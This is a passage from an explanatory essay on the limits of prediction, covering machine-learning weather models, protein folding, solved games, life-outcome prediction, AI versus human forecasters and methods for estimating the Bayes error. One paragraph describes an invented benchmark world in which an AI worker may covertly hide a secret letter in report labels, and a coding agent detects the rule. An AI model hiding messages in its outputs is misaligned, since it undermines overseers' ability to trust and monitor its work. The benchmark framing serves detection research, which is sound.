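In November 2026, Vonich and Hakim tried the reverse experiment in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates. Adjusting about 90,000 numbers again cut the day-10 error by 86%, and adjusting only 1,536 cut it by 71%. The same improvement can therefore come from changing the weather data or the model, so its size doesn't show which of them was wrong.

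They then kept a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. All other improvements had to come from adjusting GraphCast.

| Changes to the starting state | Error reduction in GraphCast | Error reduction in Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Any that help GraphCast | 79% | 14% |
| Only those that help both models | 31% | 21% |

Most of GraphCast's original gain disappeared once the changes had to work in a second model. The gain that remained is better evidence of real errors in the starting data, although both models learned from the same reconstruction and may share its faults. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result shows a longer limit, and they ask where meaningful agreement with the weather ends and overfitting begins.

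### The missing butterfly

A 2023 experiment by Selz and Craig gives a separate reason to distrust what a learned model implies about the limit. They started Pangu-Weather, a learned model, and ICON, a physics-based one, from sets of states that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty. In ICON, the differences grew sharply within hours. In Pangu-Weather, their energy only about tripled in three days, and by then it was about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. With starting differences of a realistic size, the two models behaved much alike.

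If tiny differences in the starting data grew as slowly as they do in Pangu-Weather, good enough data would allow forecasts as far ahead as anyone liked. Selz and Craig conclude that the model is wrong. Its training data contained errors about a thousand times larger than the differences in the test, so it could not learn how such tiny differences grow.

Their 2026 study tested six learned models with different designs, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some did show fast early error growth and a limit to predictability, which for GraphCast was about 15 days, close to the accepted figure. But the fast growth came from rounding errors on the graphics chips that ran the models and had little to do with rain or storms. On an ordinary processor, GraphCast's limit rose to about 17 days, and two other models no longer showed any fast growth.

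Newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts have not clearly solved the problem. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four of them and found that errors moved to larger scales over time, as they should, but that the models struggled with the rapid early growth of small errors. At a width of about 400 km, this conclusion rests mainly on one model, NeuralGCM-ENS, because the other three began with differences already at their maximum for that size and so could not show the growth. All four also started from a single date.

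Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest an explanation for the missing butterfly effect in which its absence may help forecasts. They used equations with 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, representing small features. Neural networks that were given only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks with the same design that were given all the variables at short intervals showed rapid error growth, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

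Pangu-Weather has a similar trade-off. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days but shows no butterfly effect. The version that steps forward 1 hour at a time shows something like one, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the coarser models learn the average effect of small features without following each one, and so avoid the errors that come with following them.

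More information can't lower the ceiling, so the forecasts from the richer data must be poor because of what the networks failed to learn. The difference in accuracy between the two versions of Pangu-Weather also has a simpler explanation. Each step of a forecast adds error, and a nine-day forecast takes 9 steps in one version and 216 in the other.

Selz and Craig's results show that these models are poorly suited to measuring the limit, because they lack the process that is supposed to cause it. The results don't show that the limit is right, since ICON is also a model and may exaggerate how strongly small errors affect the large patterns. Vonich and Hakim raise that possibility, but their method can't test it while it uses data from the later weather. A convincing test would be a forecast made only from data available on the day. If such forecasts reliably predicted day-by-day weather in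 the middle latitudes three weeks ahead, the simulated limit would be wrong. None has come close so far, so two weeks or slightly more remains the best estimate.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Laboratories can determine the shape by experiment, often by crystallizing the protein and studying how the crystals scatter X-rays, but this can take months or years. The prediction task is to find the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence. Biologists measure the error in ångströms (Å). A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

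In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of each chain, its typical error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best system.

The room for improvement below 1 Å depends on how closely experiments agree with each other. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues found that AlphaFold's predictions typically differed from the experimental structure by 1.0 Å, while two experimental structures of the same protein, from crystals with different packing, typically differed by 0.6 Å.

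The lowest possible error is probably less than the 0.6 Å by which experiments differ from each other. If each experiment scatters randomly around an average shape, a system that predicted the average would be closer to each experiment than the experiments are to each other by a factor of about √2, which gives an error of roughly 0.4 Å. By this estimate, more than half of AlphaFold's 1.0 Å error was avoidable. The estimate is rough because experiments can share errors, and because some of the disagreement is real, since a protein bends slightly to fit its crystal. A system also given a description of the crystal could in principle predict that part.

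AlphaFold 2 came close to the experimental limit for many proteins with one stable shape. The limit is much harder to determine for proteins that move. In 2021 DeepMind reported that AlphaFold was confident about 58% of the amino acids in human proteins. Many of the others belong to stretches with no fixed shape, so no single structure is right for them and a low confidence score can be correct.

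Other proteins switch between two or more shapes. A 2022 study of such proteins found that 94% of AlphaFold 2's predictions matched one of the known shapes and missed the other. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, has a similar weakness. The protein cereblon is open when it is alone and closes when it binds certain small molecules, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases. That error was avoidable, because its input specified whether the small molecule was there. For most moving proteins, though, biologists have one or two snapshots and don't know how much time the protein spends in each shape, so they can't calculate the best possible score.

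The structures of molecules bound to each other are also difficult to predict. AlphaFold 3 placed antibodies roughly correctly on their targets in about six cases out of ten, and only by choosing among predictions from 1,000 random starts. Repeated experiments usually give far more consistent results for where an antibody binds, so most of the error came from the system. Newer systems have probably reduced it. AlphaFold relies heavily on comparing a protein with its evolutionary relatives, which helps less with antibodies because each person's immune system makes new ones.

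### Solved games

The limit is exact in games that computers have solved. In 2007, after 18 years of intermittent computation, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but they didn't have to check them all. They worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until every line of play they needed led to one of those positions.

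So no player, human or machine, can do better than draw against perfect play. People had come close to this ceiling without knowing where it was. Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, lost very few games in more than 40 years. In 1992 he played 39 games against Schaeffer's program Chinook, and 33 were draws.

Chess is far too large to solve by working backward from every checkmate, but computers have used this method to solve every position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings. A program lists all the checkmates, marks every position from which a player can reach one in a single move, then marks every position from which a player can force one of those, and so on until it finds no more. The unmarked positions are draws. The resulting tables cover more than 400 trillion positions, including one with a forced win that takes 549 moves.

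People do much worse in chess endgames than in checkers. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with king and queen against king and rook, which books described as a routine win. Thompson's program defended using a table, which showed that Browne could win in 31 moves, but he failed to do so in the 50 the rules allowed. After studying the ending, he tried again from another position and succeeded on the 50th move.

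In 2021, researchers tested a learned system the same way, comparing Leela Chess Zero, an open program modeled on AlphaZero, with the tables for up to five pieces. Its neural network sometimes turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, when it chose moves without searching ahead, and did so far less often with search. The position was the same both times, so the mistakes that search eliminated came from too little computation. Nobody can make this comparison for a full game of Go, so although AlphaGo Zero plays better than any person, we don't know how far it is from perfect play.

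In all three fields, the evidence for the limit doesn't depend on the scores of the systems being judged against it. The quality of that evidence varies, from a proof in checkers to repeated measurements for stable proteins to a weather simulation whose accuracy people still dispute. Most real tasks have no comparable evidence. For example, nobody can rerun a patient's life from the same starting point to see how often the illness returns.

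## Predicting people's lives and world events

Amodei guessed that the ceiling is low for conflicts between people, and many social scientists would say the same about most of what happens in a person's life. Sociologists have tested this by giving many teams the same childhood records and measuring how well the best team predicted what happened to the children later.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

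In the Fragile Families Challenge, teams used data on 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, to predict six facts about them when the child was 15: the child's grades and persistence, the household's material hardship and any eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken job training. The data came from a study of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, which recruited extra families with unmarried mothers. Interviewers visited at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Teams received 12,942 variables and, for half the families, the answers to train on. Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results in 2020. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, counts 160 participating teams.

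The organizers scored entries by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best R² for grades was 0.19, so the typical error was only 10% smaller than the error from guessing the average. The best entries barely beat a formula with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status, and an earlier measure related to the outcome.

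Although the teams used very different methods, their predictions were much closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. This could mean that they had all found whatever predictive information the data contained. But they had all learned from the same 2,121 families, and too small a sample would limit every method.

A useful model of a rare event can also have a low R². According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, which reanalyzed the Challenge, only 6% of families in the training data had been through an eviction. Suppose a model gave every family's exact risk, which was 33% for a tenth of the families and 3% for the rest. Its R² would be just 0.14, and no model with the same inputs could do better. Its predictions would still be very useful to a housing charity, because they would identify the families with eleven times the risk of the others.

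### Where the errors came from

Salganik and several colleagues then went to talk to the families. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, describe 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families, including many whose child's grades had been far from the prediction of the Challenge's best model. They divide the error in two:

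expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is how much grades vary among children with identical values on every variable. It is the counterpart of Bayes error for numerical outcomes. Learning error is the squared gap between the model's prediction and those children's true average grade.

The interviews revealed three sources of irreducible error. One was events that happened after the last measurement. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood until her father died and her mother became depressed, and she eventually dropped out of high school. In another case, Charles, who attended an online school, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. For one term he had taken his classes in the basement, where he played video games, and his grades recovered after his mother put a stop to it.

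Other facts existed early enough to be used in the predictions, but the survey didn't record them. Lola got 3.75, above the predicted 3.04, perhaps because an elderly neighbor got her ready for school each morning and her grandparents had given her an address in a better school district. The survey also measured some things too coarsely. At age 9, Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest answer available. This put a frightening and sometimes violent relationship in the same category as a distant one.

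These stories are convincing as examples, but they can't show how much of the error was irreducible. People can nearly always find a reason for bad grades afterward, though it helps a little that the person leading each interview didn't know the child's grades. Plenty of children who lose a parent also keep up at school. The data had so many variables that no two children were identical, so nobody could measure the irreducible error by comparing identical children either.

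Learning error was probably large as well. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who cuts the variables to 1,000 and allows only simple effects and interactions between pairs. The model would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate, or 236 for every child in the training data. Adding families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Adding variables would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the model would have more to learn from the same number of families.

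### Hundreds of outcomes instead of six

The Challenge's six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome.

| Outcome at age 15 | R² | Reduction in typical error compared with guessing the average |
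|---|---|---|
| Biological parents married to each other | 0.63 | 39% |
| Height | 0.62 | 38% |
| Household income | 0.53 | 31% |
| Median for scales that combine several answers | 0.06 | 3% |
| Median for all 484 outcomes | 0.03 | 1.5% |

For the median outcome, the selected model's R² was only 0.01 higher than that of a formula with a single variable. The gain was about 0.3 for height at age 15, but a formula with two variables, the child's sex and height percentile at age 9, predicted height as well as any model the researchers' search had found.

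Scales, which combine several answers, were more predictable than other outcomes, probably because chance events partly cancel out. Grades averaged over four years would likewise have hidden Charles's term in the basement. So the ceiling is low partly because the predictions were about a single moment.

One result suggests that the models hadn't reached that ceiling. For 31% of outcomes, the one-variable formula beat the model the search selected, even though the formula was one of the candidates. The sample was too small to identify the best candidate. Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only half of their 4,242 families, keeping the rest for a final check, and haven't tried newer models that first train on many other tables of data. Their study is strong evidence that standard methods predict poorly from a survey of this size, but much weaker evidence about how much predictive information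 the survey contains.

### Larger records and better questions

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens et al., 2023) describes life2vec, a model trained on a decade of Danish government records covering millions of people. It uses the same type of neural network as ChatGPT and processes each diagnosis, job or change of income in a person's life like a word in a text. It predicted early deaths and some answers to a personality questionnaire better than earlier methods.

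The life2vec result contradicts the idea that complex models never add much to simple ones in predicting people's lives, but it is consistent with the Challenge's results. Medical diagnoses are strong predictors of who will die in the next few years, while Challenge participants had to predict a teenager's grades six years after the last measurement. Nobody has shown that life2vec could predict such grades.

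Success at predicting deaths can also sound more impressive than it is. Suppose 1% of people die within four years, and a model flags 80% of them along with 20% of the survivors. In a test with equal numbers of people who died and people who survived, the model would be right 80% of the time. In the general population, 96% of the people it flagged would survive.

*LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model that reads life histories from long-running surveys and predicts the next event. It correctly predicted both the event and the person's age when it happened 35.3% of the time, more than twice as often as the next-best method, so the older methods had missed a lot of the information in the records. But the next event is often routine, such as finishing a course, and Lundberg and colleagues had already named short time horizons as a likely exception to their pessimism.

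Asking a better question can improve predictions more than adding people to the data. Cantrell and colleagues cite a Dutch comparison in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a huge government registry, largely because the survey included a question about whether people intended to have children. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, language models used childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict how far they went in school. The predictions were about as accurate as those based on genetic data or expert assessments, or more accurate. A ceiling estimated from one survey therefore applies only to that survey's questions.

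### Posts and songs that spread

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to separate a model's shortcomings from limits on how predictable the world is. They predicted how widely posts would spread on Twitter, using a very large dataset on the users, the content and how earlier posts had done. Their best models explained less than half the variance.

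To find out whether better models could have explained the rest, the researchers simulated posts spreading through a similar network. This let them release the same post many times and see how much the results differed. Prediction could be very accurate only if posts were almost equally appealing and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing they were. If either condition was slightly relaxed, the highest possible accuracy fell to about that of the real models.

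Small errors in judging a post's appeal can cause large errors in predicting how widely it will spread. If each share leads to R further shares on average, and R is below 1, the expected total is 1/(1 − R). This total is 10 when R is 0.90 and 20 when R is 0.95, so misjudging the post's appeal by about 5% changes the forecast by a factor of two. Even when R is known to be exactly 0.90, chance makes the total hard to predict. Under the usual assumption that the number of further shares follows a Poisson distribution, 41% of posts are never shared again, while a few spread so far that the standard deviation of the total is 30, three times the average.

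The weakness of this approach is that the programmer decides how random people are. In the simulation, whether someone shares a post is a weighted coin flip. A real person shares it for a reason, such as being bored or seeing their hometown mentioned, and a forecaster with enough information might know that reason. The simulated bound is convincing for forecasters who know only what Martin and colleagues knew.

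An earlier experiment, reported by Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts in 2006, avoided the problem by using real people. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site assigned some visitors at random to eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often others in the same world had downloaded each song. One song, "Lockdown", came first in one world and 40th in another. The songs were the same and the audiences differed only by chance, so no forecast based on the songs and the type of audience could have been right in both worlds. A forecast that also used the first few hundred downloads could have been much more accurate.

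### The claim that people are near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools.

They argue that people have always extended their abilities with tools, so AI's real competitor is a person who uses software. They accept that machines far surpass people at chess, where fast calculation matters a great deal, but think few real tasks are like that. In many real tasks, they argue, chance makes much of the error unavoidable, and trained people are already close to the minimum possible error. If so, more intelligence could improve the results only a little.

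This claim is that the ceiling is low and that people are near it. Evidence of a low ceiling doesn't show that people are near it. In medicine, for instance, doctors working alone scored far below what a machine could reach on the same cases.

When the essay appeared in April 2025, the results so far supported it. The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests between teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, AI programs that research questions and submit probabilities. The score on a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the results for the whole series.

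| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question | Extra probability they typically gave to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | 12% |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | 9% |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | 19% |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 0.3% |

The summer result is a statistical tie. Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so either the bots or the professionals could be slightly ahead. In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places, ahead of every bot.

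In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone. It was the first time an AI had won (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). This is weaker evidence than the team comparison, partly because a bot can revise every forecast whenever the news changes, which most human entrants don't have time to do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches, even though he works with a company whose AI came third in the spring Cup and he has changed his mind in AI's favor since 2025.

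### ForecastBench and the market price

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which tests AI systems against "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, its organizers at the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported rough equality but did not claim that AI had won. The comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall.

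Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the AI systems receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price, so a program that copied it would look excellent. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* similarly complains that models that rely on the market will follow it even when it overreacts. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but the complaint is fair. It doesn't apply to the questions ForecastBench generates from economic and other data, where 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

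Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the superforecasters scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index and the best AI system scored 68.8. A forecaster who always answers 50% would score 50, and one with perfect foresight would score 100. Harford describes 68.9 as much better than guesswork and much worse than omniscience.

The ceiling is probably below a perfect score, though. The index is 100 × (1 − √E), where E is the average squared error of the probabilities. If every question had one answer with a true chance of 89%, a forecaster who knew this would have an E of 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.098, and would score about 69. So forecasters at 68.9 could be far below the ceiling or already at it, depending on how random the events were.

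### A shared ceiling or a crossing point

On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, the bots matched the professionals because both had reached the same limit, and the lead should stay near zero as models improve. Alternatively, the bots were in the process of overtaking the professionals, and the summer of 2026 was when their scores happened to match. The scores at that point would be equal under either explanation.

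The slowdown after spring 2026 fits a shared ceiling, since the gap had shrunk by almost 19 points over the previous year and then shrank by only one. But the margins of error are several points wide, and one season is weak evidence. De Neufville leans against a shared ceiling because the bots still have faults that look easy to fix, such as being unable to read some web pages that people can. They also put in much more effort than people do, and he describes one that worked through election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

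If bots led human forecasters by 10 points for several seasons with the same information, that would refute the idea of a shared ceiling. A tie that lasted for years would be harder to interpret because De Neufville notes that top human forecasters already use AI for research, so better models could raise both teams' scores. Professionals working without AI would be a better benchmark for this question, even if people with AI tools are the fairer comparison for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

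Human and AI forecasters can also score equally because they make the same mistakes. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. Alexander counts this forecast among their failures. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but repeated errors in the same direction mean that better forecasts were possible.

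Metaculus could use the forecasts it already has to test whether the professionals and the bots are at the same ceiling. For any question and any set of information, only one probability has the best expected score, so two teams at the same ceiling would agree on every question. Suppose an event has a true chance of 50%, and the professionals say 40% while the bots say 60%. Their expected scores are equal, but both are 2 points lower than that of a 50% forecast. So if the average of the two teams' forecasts clearly scored better than either team's own, at least one team would be below the ceiling for their combined information.

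The Forecasting Research Institute is also testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Alexander says the aim is to study forecasts of what would happen if one thing changed, which AI was worse at when the institute last tested it. Researchers can also replay a saved game as often as they like, so they can find the true chance of each outcome and see how close a forecaster comes to it. The result would apply only to the game, because real politics may be more or less random.

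### Forecasts that change events

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. A newspaper that predicts a bank's collapse may start a run on the bank, and a warning that a student is likely to fail may get the student a tutor. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz's observation that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there.

Suppose a student has a 60% chance of failing if no forecast is published, and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers that risk by half a point because the school responds. A published forecast of 60% would be wrong because it would cut the risk to 30%, whereas a forecast of 40% would be right because it would cut the risk to 40%. The best public forecast therefore differs from the best private one, and finding it requires a model of how people will react.

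Sometimes no definite forecast can be right. If an enemy publishes a forecast of where a general will attack, and the general always attacks somewhere else, every such forecast fails, for the same reason that any predictor fails on Legg's flipped sequences. The enemy can still forecast accurately by keeping the forecast secret. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, and its questions rarely concern anyone who would act on the forecasts, so its scores mostly avoid this problem. If governments and banks consulted an AI forecaster before every decision, its scores would be much harder to interpret.

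## Tests for a ceiling, and why they need strong systems

When researchers don't know the true chance of each outcome, they have to estimate the best possible score. They can base the estimate on how well people do, how often similar cases turn out differently, how unsure people are about each case, or how closely two measurements of the same thing agree. If they overestimate the Bayes error, which is the lowest possible error rate, the ceiling looks too low and a system can seem finished when it could still improve. An underestimate may lead engineers to spend years trying to make an improvement that isn't possible.

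### Human error as a stand-in

Andrew Ng teaches engineers to use human error as a rough substitute for Bayes error, the lowest error rate any program could achieve, on tasks that people do well. In one of his examples, a cat-recognition program gets 8% of its training photographs wrong and 10% of new ones. If people get 1% wrong, the program has about 7 points of avoidable error on the training photographs, so a larger model or longer training should help. If the photographs are so blurry that people get 7.5% wrong, only half a point is avoidable. The engineers would then do better to work on the 2-point gap between training and new photographs, for example by collecting more data.

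The answer depends on which people they ask. In another of Ng's examples, ordinary people misread 3% of a set of medical images, a typical doctor 1%, an experienced doctor 0.7% and a team of experienced doctors 0.5%. He uses the team's figure because the Bayes error can't be higher than an error rate that someone has achieved, though it could be much lower. Ng also says the method stops helping once a system outperforms the best people. If the system's error is 0.3%, nobody can work out from the team's 0.5% how much of the 0.3% is avoidable.

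### Guessing the next letter

In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English by having people guess text. A volunteer read the start of a passage and guessed the next letter or space until they got it right. When they had seen the previous 100 letters, their first guess was right about 80% of the time.

Shannon then calculated entropy from the number of guesses. He imagined that the volunteer had an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the number of guesses for each letter (1, 1, 2, 1 and so on), the twin could reconstruct the whole passage. So the text can't contain more information than those numbers do, and Shannon calculated that they contain 1.3 bits per letter. For comparison, letters and spaces picked at random would have 4.75 bits each, and an estimate based only on how common each word is gives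 about 2.6 bits per letter.

Shannon's lower figure, 0.6 bits, is much less reliable, because its formula assumes that the volunteer always guesses the most likely remaining letter next. Suppose a text alternates between 0 and 1, and a volunteer who hasn't noticed the pattern guesses at random. Half of the first guesses are right, so the formula gives a minimum of 1 bit per symbol, but the true entropy is zero. Only the upper end of Shannon's range holds for an imperfect guesser.

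*The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports that nobody improved on Shannon's method until 1978, when Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter. Bets show how confident a person is, as well as which letter they think is most likely. On the same text, Cover and King lowered the upper bound only slightly, to 1.25 bits.

Language models play the same game with exact probabilities. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages. With 100 characters of context, the models' loss was within Shannon's bounds. It kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of leveling off. Shannon had thought the entropy was already close to a plateau at around 100 letters.

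The comparison is loose, because the web pages included capitals and punctuation, while Shannon's passages came from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. The result also depends on the kind of text. On poems, the loss did seem to level off, though Scheibner and colleagues can't tell whether that is because poems have fewer long-range patterns or because the models were trained on less poetry. In a model they trained, predictions from short contexts soon became about as good as they would get, while predictions from long contexts improved much more slowly. A half-trained model would therefore make English seem to have fewer long-range patterns than it does.

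Converting between units adds more uncertainty. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a loss of 2.56 nats per token and describes this as consistent with 1 bit per character, since a token is roughly 3 to 4 characters. That range gives 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. With the 4.8 characters per token that Scheibner and colleagues measured for one of their models, the same loss would be below 0.8 bits.

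Lowering these upper bounds on the entropy requires a better predictor. The fitted constant of 0.46 bits per byte for recent web text is below Shannon's minimum, but it comes from extrapolation, and no model has reached it.

### Similar cases with different answers

Another approach is to look for nearly identical cases with different labels. The simplest version gives each new case the label of the most similar known case. With unlimited data, the two cases are practically identical, so the method is wrong exactly when identical cases have different labels. If 10% of identical cases have the rarer label, the method is wrong 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time.

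In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, for two possible labels and unlimited data,

Bayes error ≤ nearest-neighbor error ≤ 2 × Bayes error × (1 − Bayes error)

A nearest-neighbor error of 18% therefore puts the Bayes error between 10% and 18%. It's 10% if every case is equally uncertain, as in the calculation above. It's 18% if 36% of cases are coin flips and the rest are certain, because the nearest-neighbor rule and the best possible rule both get half of the coin flips wrong.

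Real datasets are finite, and the nearest neighbor may not be very near. To measure how much this matters, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) invented small worlds in *ProbabilityBench* for which they could calculate the Bayes error exactly. In one, the task is to predict from a short memo whether a company will default on its debts. Default depends on eight factors, as well as the industry, the state of the economy and a random adjustment that never appears in the memo. With all eight factors in the memo, the Bayes error is 2.6%. Leaving out the company's cash reserves raises it to 10.8%, and also leaving out how soon its loans come due raises it to 16.7%.

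Even with 4,000 companies, the range from the Cover–Hart formula often lay entirely above the true Bayes error, especially when the memo included all eight factors. There are 78,732 possible combinations of the relevant facts, so the most similar company in the sample usually differed in something important. Adding companies improved the estimates only slowly. Removing irrelevant details, such as the number of charts in the annual report, also helped but didn't solve the problem. The method underestimated the ceiling, and its error was largest where the true ceiling was highest.

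In another of the invented worlds, an AI worker labels each report with 16 random-looking letters, and may have hidden a secret letter at a position that depends on the type of report. The task is to tell whether it did. No two labels are alike, so comparing whole labels reveals nothing, and Dai and colleagues didn't run the nearest-neighbor estimates. A weaker method would have done no better than chance on this data, but a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, worked out the rule from 50 solved examples in one test. Its program had an expected accuracy of 98.1%, exactly the ceiling.

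### Graded labels

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the Bayes error from graded labels, which give a probability for each case instead of a plain yes or no. The Bayes error is the average chance of the less likely answer, so they average the smaller of each case's two probabilities and don't need to search for similar cases. If four images have a 100%, 90%, 60% and 5% chance of a yes, the estimate is the average of 0%, 10%, 40% and 5%, or about 14%.

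This doesn't require a trained model or access to the images, so a hospital could do it without sharing patient records. It also requires few cases. With 1,000 correct probabilities, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being within about 2 percentage points of the true value.

The hard part is getting correct probabilities. The usual method is to have several people label each case and count the votes. If three people vote on a case where two labels are equally likely, the minority's share of the vote is zero a quarter of the time and one third otherwise, so it averages 25% when it should be 50%. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* proves that having few votes can only bias the estimated Bayes error downward, which makes the ceiling look too high, and that this bias shrinks quickly when most cases are clear. For 10,000 photographs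 with about 50 votes each, the earlier guarantee allowed a bias of up to 56 percentage points, and the new one allows less than 0.3. But the new guarantee requires an upper limit on the Bayes error, for which the researchers used the error rate of a very good image classifier.

Ishida and colleagues had already used the votes to estimate the Bayes error for these photographs, and that classifier, a Vision Transformer, had an error below the estimate, which is impossible if the estimate is right. They suspected that the test photographs had influenced the classifier's training, but its error was still too low on a fresh set.

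They concluded that the votes and the official labels measured different things. The voters had seen the photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, while the official labels started from the search terms that had found the full-size versions. When the researchers scored the model against labels drawn from the votes, its error was about equal to the estimate or slightly above it. They noticed the mismatch because the model beat the supposed limit, and they could not have found it from the votes alone.

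People who give a probability directly, such as a doctor who feels 70% sure, may be systematically too confident or too cautious. Adjusting their numbers to match actual outcomes isn't enough to make the estimated Bayes error accurate. Suppose half of all patients are ill and the symptoms always show which half. A doctor who says "50%" for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but the estimated Bayes error is 50% when the true one is zero. The successor paper recommends isotonic calibration, which adjusts the doctor's numbers but keeps the ranking of the patients. With enough cases, this gives the right Bayes error as long as the ranking is right.

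Accuracy is a poor score when one answer is rare, so Ushio and colleagues extended the graded-label method to AUC and to the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates for the two answers. Suppose 10% of patients are ill, and a blood test flags 20% of patients, of whom 45% are ill. The most accurate rule is still to call everyone healthy, with an error of 10%. Its balanced error rate is 50%, compared with 11% for following the blood test.

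Researchers can also check an estimator on real data by adding a known amount of noise. If the Bayes error is 5% and they flip one label in ten at random, the Bayes error should rise to 14%, and a good estimator's result should rise with it. Dai and colleagues point out that the standard version of this check also uses the error of the best available system as an upper limit on the Bayes error, which is only valid if that system hasn't overfitted the test.

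### Measuring the same thing twice

Repeated measurements can be used to estimate the best possible score without building a predictor. Suppose a student's test result is their true skill plus a random error that is independent each time. The reliability of the test is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences in skill, and it equals the correlation between two sittings. If the two sittings correlate at 0.64, predictions based on exact knowledge of every student's skill would explain 64% of the variation in results. Those predictions would correlate with the results at √0.64 = 0.8, and no predictor without information about the random errors could do better.

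This cap applies to one sitting. The average of two sittings has a reliability of 0.78, which raises the cap to 0.88, and averaging four sittings raises it to 0.94.

The cap can be wrong in either direction. If a badly worded question misleads the same students both times, its effect counts as skill and the cap comes out too high. The cap comes out too low if some students study between the two sittings, because their real improvement counts as error. A predictor with extra inputs, such as how each student slept the night before, could also exceed the cap, because those inputs would carry some information about the errors.

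Repeating a decision works in a similar way. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. Because both committees judged the same papers, we can apply the Cover–Hart formula without having to find similar cases. The formula gives a Bayes error of between about 15% and 25% for predicting a committee's decision from the paper alone.

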